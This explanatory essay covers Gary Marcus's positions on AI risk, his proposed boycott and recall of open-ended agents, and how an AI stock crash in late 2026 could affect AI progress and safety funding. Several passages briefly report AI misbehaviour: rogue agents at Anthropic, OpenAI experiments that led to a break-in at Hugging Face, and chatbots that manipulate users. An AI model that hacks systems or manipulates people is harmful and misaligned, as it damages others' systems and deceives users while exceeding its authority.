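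Marcus responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic within hours, in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (2026). He disagreed with Coxon about the timing, and said Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon and neglected current harms. But he found Coxon's account of how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think "disconcerting (and plausible)". Josh Marshall recommended Marcus's response in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. Marshall thought left-leaning critics who reflexively dismissed the warning as a scare were relying too easily on their assumptions.

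The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus defended Coxon against false stories about his career. He trusted Coxon to say what his former colleagues believed, but thought he had no special knowledge of how a war between people and machines would go. Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but says no one has convincingly shown how it would kill everybody, even if it wanted to. He also says that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever "doomers" predict the end of the world. This version of the advertising claim is only about the effects of the warnings, and Marcus has no better evidence for it than other sceptics do.

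Between these two posts he published *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), which relies heavily on Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Marcus can use this without sharing Hubinger's fear, because a company that thinks its work might kill everyone and carries on without a plan is reckless even if it is wrong about the danger. He sums up his own view as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". The catastrophes he does take seriously include AI-made pathogens, wars started or escalated by disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

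Marcus calls the boycott a last resort because he has lost faith in the government since his Senate testimony. He would prefer a pause in building, or at least deploying, "incorrigible AI", by which he means AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. He opposes a permanent ban on superintelligence. When people object that China would continue anyway, he answers that it is time to make a deal with China.

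Newport says the boycott targets Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and he calls it "a good start". But he also thinks the companies could give up the dangerous kind of agent with almost no effect on their projected revenue. If so, cancelling a chatbot subscription withholds money from a fairly harmless product, and the boycott can work only by pressuring the companies to change something else.

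Marcus's technical remedy is to "make determinism the central mission". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, and Marcus points out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. That is true, but determinism is probably not the reason. A route planner is safe largely because it can do little besides plan routes. A deterministic program can still give the same wrong answer every time, and making a language model deterministic would not make it truthful.

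In October Marcus went further, warning that AI will cost lives and that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks are insufficient, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Five days later, after *The New York Times* reported on rogue agents at Anthropic, he published *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026). He wanted the government to impose a temporary recall, as it might for a car with defective brakes. A recall follows from his argument better than the boycott does, because it targets systems that are both unreliable and able to act. But it could also cover many of the programming agents that Newport considers safe.

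### Is he too calm about extinction?

People who expect extinction can ask why doubts about timing should lower Marcus's concern so much. If superintelligence arrives in 2045 instead of 2030, humanity is safer only if somebody uses the extra years well. Marcus largely agrees. In *Hard-forked!*, he says he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models but "wouldn’t bet the entire species on it". He thinks even a 5 per cent chance that he is wrong is reason enough to start work on a global treaty, because treaties tend to take a decade.

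So Marcus's low p(doom) has to depend mostly on human resilience. At a conference in June 2026, Shapira argued that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will align the first ones, and that the long-run outcome is lethal even if somebody does. Marcus rejects the first claim but disagrees less with the second, having called the idea of building alignment through training data alone "a mess". His point about diversity works well for a pathogen or a war, which can't plan how to find survivors, but is much weaker against an opponent that plans better than people do and can keep trying. The survivors might also never regain control of their future. Marcus might call that dystopia rather than doom, so part of his disagreement with Shapira may be about wording.

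Marcus's record on timing is mixed. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus publicly disagreed, and by his account in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, an investor offered to raise the proposed bet to $10 million. Musk's date passed without such an AI. But the blogger Scott Alexander cited Marcus's lists of GPT models' mistakes and said that later versions quickly fixed most of them. According to Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent to GPT-3's 63. He thought this suggested that the model might be doing what people do, only worse.

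Marcus replies that a model can solve particular examples, which may since have entered its training data, without overcoming the general class of error. In December 2024 he listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had robustly solved. That claim is now hard to maintain. By September 2026 he was writing about the dispute over credit for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

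Marcus's preferred design creates a harder problem for him. According to Grande AI Hub (2026), in April 2026 he called Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM". He argued that it was "NOT a pure LLM", because the company had put conventional rule-based code around the language model. He can fairly claim this as a vindication. But if companies are already building hybrids, the failure of language models to reach AGI by themselves is no longer much reason to expect a long wait.

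### Does he comfort people who call AI fake?

The technology journalist Casey Newton made nearly the opposite complaint in December 2024. He divided the debate between people who say that AI "is fake and sucks" and people who think it is "real and dangerous", and he associated Marcus with the view that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever". Marcus replied that this was not his view and that Newton had set up a false choice. He argued that an AI that is blind to facts can still produce propaganda, and said he had always expected language models to survive as one tool among many. Stiefel, in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, likewise thinks the sceptics Newton attacked are more likely to believe both that AI is overhyped and that it is dangerous.

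Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn’t say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but argued that his work is useful to people who do say it, because it lends the idea academic credentials. Marcus objected that Newton was holding him responsible for a view he doesn't hold. Newton's charge is a little unfair, but Marcus later made the same kind of charge against "doomers", whom he blames for enriching companies that many of them want to stop. Both charges depend on how listeners were affected, and neither Newton nor Marcus offers much evidence of that.

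Marcus is closest to Ed Zitron on the finances of AI. Fortune (2025) dates Marcus's warnings about a possible bubble to 2023. Zitron treats the fear of AI as marketing, but Marcus thinks at least some people at the AI companies are sincere in their fear, and he finds it terrifying that they carry on anyway.

Marcus shares Emily Bender's concern for present harms and her wish that people would stop using chatbots. In a post that the National Education Policy Center republished, Bender describes meeting someone who could not talk relatives out of using them "despite all of the associated harms". But Bender and Alex Hanna reject alignment as a project, while Marcus says he would like to work on it himself if he had the right funding. He would also lift his ban once the companies got their "house in order", because a small part of him still believes, as he did at ten, that AI could be a force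 for good.

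## What a market crash would do to AI progress and safety work

Ed Zitron and Gary Marcus have both warned of a bust, a sharp and lasting fall in AI share prices and investment. People who fear extinction from AI argue about whether a bust would help or harm their cause. It might slow the development of dangerous AI, but it might also take money and credibility from people trying to make AI safe.

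### AI shares in late 2026

On 2 November 2026 the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell into a correction (a drop of at least 10 per cent from a recent peak) for the third time that year (MarketWatch, *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount*, 2026). Three days later the S&P 500, a broader index of American shares, fell 4.4 per cent in its worst day since April 2025, and Nvidia fell 9.3 per cent (AP, *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026). By 25 November Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its October peak (Bomey, *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades*, 2026). Nvidia was down another 7.6 per cent by early afternoon on 4 December, and the S&P 500 lost 1.47 per cent that day (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026).

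Investors had several reasons to sell. In early November AP cited high borrowing costs and the chance that governments would pause data-centre construction after Democratic victories in the midterm elections. Part of Nvidia's fall followed a scandal over advanced chips that ended up in China, during which the company briefly lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In December investors learned that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets. AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) describes a deeper doubt about whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to repay the spending on it. None of these reports says that the models have stopped improving.

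The falls are not yet a bust, because investors are still supplying money. Canelakes reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale during the turmoil. On 4 December its shares briefly reached their highest price since trading began.

### From share prices to capability

Share prices matter to AI progress because companies raise money by selling new shares, and a low price means giving up more of the company for the same sum. Lenders also become more cautious when prices fall. When one investor buys Nvidia shares from another, none of the money reaches a data centre, but the money that companies raise pays for chips and researchers. Chips supply training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers look for better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, though they need chips for their experiments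 too. More compute and better algorithms make the models more capable.

Suppose some advance in AI requires a hundred times today's training compute. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is log(100) ÷ log(g) years. The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and, for OpenAI, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Yearly growth | What has grown at about this rate | Years to a hundredfold rise |
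|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Training compute of leading language models | 2.9 |
| 4-fold | OpenAI's total computing power, 2024–2025 | 3.3 |
| 2.5-fold | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 5.0 |
| 1.5-fold | Chip performance per dollar | 11.4 |

A bust would push the industry towards the bottom row. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Together these produce roughly the fivefold growth in the top row. If training budgets stopped growing, better chips would be the main remaining source of growth, and the same increase in computing power would take about four times as long.

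In 2024 the writer Benjamin Todd guessed that a 50 per cent fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimates of how long AI will take to transform the world. Compute figures make this guess look reasonable for a fairly long bust, though he did not derive it from them. The length of a bust probably matters more than its depth. If training budgets stayed flat for three years and fivefold annual growth then resumed, any given level of compute would arrive about 2.2 years late. If companies halved their budgets once and then immediately resumed the old growth rate, the delay would be only about five months.

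Growth in training compute may slow soon even without a market crash. Companies have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months by around 2027, beyond which longer runs would stop making economic sense. If compute growth slowed in 2028, people could mistakenly blame a crash for a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

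### What would soften the blow

In a later reply to a reader, Todd said that past investment had already "baked in" much of the growth in compute, so spending cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Existing chips would also keep working. If the computing power of new chips had grown 2.5-fold a year and spending then froze, the next year's purchases would still nearly double the world's total stock of computing power, ignoring worn-out chips. Growth would slow each year after that.

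Todd added that share prices could crash without investment falling much, because the largest cloud companies have steady revenues. He found this less plausible when he replied than he had in 2024, since companies now borrow more of the money they spend on compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that annual investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion and used up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the build-out. Those companies now have less to spare for supporting AI developers in a crash, but a rich backer is still useful protection. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a commenter on the forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* expects Microsoft and Amazon to be able to rescue OpenAI and Anthropic.

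Companies that survived could also buy the assets of those that failed. A commenter on another forum post, *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, estimates that the models of 2031 could use 200 to 400 times the compute of the best models in use at the time of the comment, and that a bust might reduce this by a factor of up to three. The commenter assumes that at least one company, perhaps Google, can pay for 2 to 4 gigawatts of training compute out of revenue. On those numbers, a bust would slow progress but not come close to stopping it.

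A crash could speed up some AI research by making chips cheap. Companies can cut spending on training quickly, but a data centre needs years of customers to pay for itself, so a crash would leave a glut of computing power. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* treats this glut as a danger, because researchers who no longer had to produce chatbots could spend the three or more years that the chips last trying new designs. If Cal Newport is right that superintelligence requires new inventions, a crash might help researchers find one.

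AI can also do more of the research itself. METR concluded that AI probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up in research at Anthropic, so a company that had to lay off researchers might be set back less than it would have been in 2024. But AI needs chips to do this research, so it can replace lost staff better than it can replace lost data centres.

State support is less dependable. Anton Leicht points out in *Bubble Politics* that AI companies already rely on governments as customers and for favourable treatment on permits, energy and copyright. If politicians came to think AI had been a fad, they might withdraw this help just when companies needed it. The election results that frightened investors in November suggest some might withdraw it anyway. Chinese laboratories have large technology companies behind them too, such as Alibaba and Tencent, so an American bust might slow them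 less, though a loss of faith in AI profits could spread to Chinese investors.

In the pessimistic case, disappointing models drive investors away, companies cut costs, and the next models disappoint as well. A reader who had worried about this loop told Todd that the "baked in" point made it seem less likely. The loop would be most likely if the bust began because models had stopped improving, since more money would then buy little progress and investors would have no obvious reason to return.

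### How a fall in shares reaches safety grants

A bust could affect safety work before it affected AI progress, because donors' wealth would fall as soon as share prices did. Todd warned in 2024 that many donors to AI safety hold investments that rise and fall with AI companies. Other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall at the same time, so even donors who had sold their AI shares might be much poorer.

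Coefficient Giving, one of the best-known funders of AI safety, shows how closely safety funding is connected to the AI market. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, set it up. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), though that total also covers global health, animal welfare and other causes. In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, but any grants that depend on the stake are still exposed to Anthropic's share price.

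Much larger sums may come from Anthropic itself. The company has put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches shares that employees pledge to charity. Canelakes reports an estimate that the fund, pledges and matches were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. The same shares were worth about $144 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80 per cent of their own shares. Those shares were worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the price of the public sale. In its filing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. AI safety will receive only part of all this money, and the founders have not decided who will get theirs.

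A fall in Anthropic's share price could reduce funding for AI safety research. In a hypothetical case, a long-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares to a charity that researches AI safety. The company matches them three for one, so the charity expects 4,000 shares, worth about $350,000 at $87.64 each. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the price halves before then, the charity receives shares worth about $175,000, enough to employ one researcher for a year instead of two if each costs $175,000.

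Because so little of this money has arrived, a fall in 2027 would mostly shrink the grants charities hope for, rather than those they already have. Organisations that had hired people before the money arrived would be hit hardest. In its first weeks of trading, Anthropic's share price didn't closely follow other AI shares. On 23 November the Nasdaq rose about 6 per cent while Anthropic fell 1.4 per cent. This might protect donors who hold its shares when Nvidia has a bad day, but probably not in an industry-wide bust.

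Todd notes one consolation, which investors call mission hedging. A donor who holds AI shares has more to give when AI advances faster than expected, and less when it slows and the danger is further off. But a safety donor with a fortune in AI shares also has a financial reason to oppose a pause. The extra time from a slowdown may also not make up for the lost money. Suppose that donors would have given $100 million a year for the five years before a dangerous AI arrived, or $500 million in all. If a bust halved their giving and delayed the AI by two years, the field would get $350 million over seven years. Work that mainly needs time, such as negotiating the treaty Marcus wants, might still benefit, but a laboratory with salaries to pay would be worse off.

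### Would a crash help the case for restricting AI?

Todd expects a crash to damage safety work through public opinion as well as money. People who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who fell for another bubble, and new laws would be harder to pass for some years. Cuts would lower morale, leading to quarrels and then more hostile press. He does not think this backlash would be rational, because a crash might lengthen his timelines without much changing his view of how many resources safety deserves. He advises planning for tighter funding and not exaggerating what AI will do in the short term, so that the case for safety doesn't appear to depend on those predictions.

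Todd thinks any of several events could set off a crash, such as a recession, higher interest rates, or a year in which AI revenue merely failed to double. Leicht, writing after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, gives a more specific explanation, which is that investors have bet on futures that cannot all happen. For example, some data centres will pay off only if a few countries run AI for the whole world, and others only if every country insists on running its own. As it becomes clear which future is coming, the bets on other futures fail, nervous investors sell, and the public concludes that AI was a bubble, even though the technology may be as strong as ever.

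Leicht is confident that the leading developers will keep making progress, because companies have mostly committed the money for the next few years of computing power, which he says is arguably enough to build AGI. That last claim is far less certain, since nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. He worries more about advocates of AI policy, including safety policy, who won their reputations by predicting faster progress than officials expected. Officials keep old memos and will compare the predictions in them with the fallen share prices. He advises advocates who relied on aggressive forecasts to keep quiet for a while after a crash, because insisting that they never promised high share prices would only remind people of what they did predict.

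This advice suits someone whose case consists of forecasts. By late 2026 advocates could also point to events, such as the OpenAI experiments that led to the hacking of Hugging Face. A fall in Nvidia's shares would not change the fact that the break-in happened, and advocates who kept quiet would leave Zitron to explain what the crash meant.

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a crash would be an opportunity to restrict AI. It assumes that AI companies will keep losing money until investors stop covering the losses, which it put at more than $5 billion a year each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Executives short of money would find it harder to fight restrictions, journalists would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the waste. The post agrees with Todd and Leicht that people would then ridicule warnings about powerful AI, so it concludes that the push for restrictions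 should come from outside the AI safety community. It recommends funding experienced organisers to build a movement of groups that already object to AI, such as artists, environmentalists and some Christians. It prefers this to waiting for an AI disaster to change people's minds, partly because the disaster might kill many people.

Commenters on the post doubt that a bust would be so dramatic. AI companies might fail one at a time, and a richer company could absorb each of them while people kept using the products. The outrage would then come mainly from investors, who are used to losses. Anthropic's share sale also makes the loss of funding described in the post look less likely for that company, at least for now. Campaigners may not need to wait for a bust, because in November 2026 voters were already wary of AI and data centres during the boom, and the prospect of restrictions was itself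 helping to push share prices down.

The remaining post, *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, is the most pessimistic about the technology. It argues that a bubble would mean language models are not a quick route to AGI, because if they were, there would be no bubble. This inference is weak. The post itself notes that free models are at most about a year behind the best ones, so a company might transform the economy and still be unable to charge enough to recover its costs. As evidence, the post also said that the best models were improving only slowly outside coding, which is hard to reconcile with METR's later measurements and AI's recent results in mathematics.

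If the post's assumption is right, researchers would have more time before AGI but would face a hostile public. The post accepts that OpenAI's talk of AGI risk is advertising, and expects people to dismiss all such talk as salesmanship. It recommends Zitron's financial research but calls his attacks on AI safety vitriolic, and it predicts that he would seem to have been right. Funders would move on, and talented young people would choose other subjects.

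The post argues that research on the misbehaviour of existing AI would keep its value. A chatbot that manipulates its users, or a recommendation system that exploits their weaknesses, is often pursuing a simple goal in a way nobody intended, which is a small version of the problem people fear from superintelligence. The post therefore proposes working more closely with AI ethics researchers, who already study such harms. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna would be difficult allies, but the work would not require them to agree about AGI. The post also recommends that researchers work out why language models fell short, and whether anyone could have identified the obstacles in advance. Otherwise, when the next promising technology appears, they could make the same claims about self-improving machines with no better way of knowing whether they were true.
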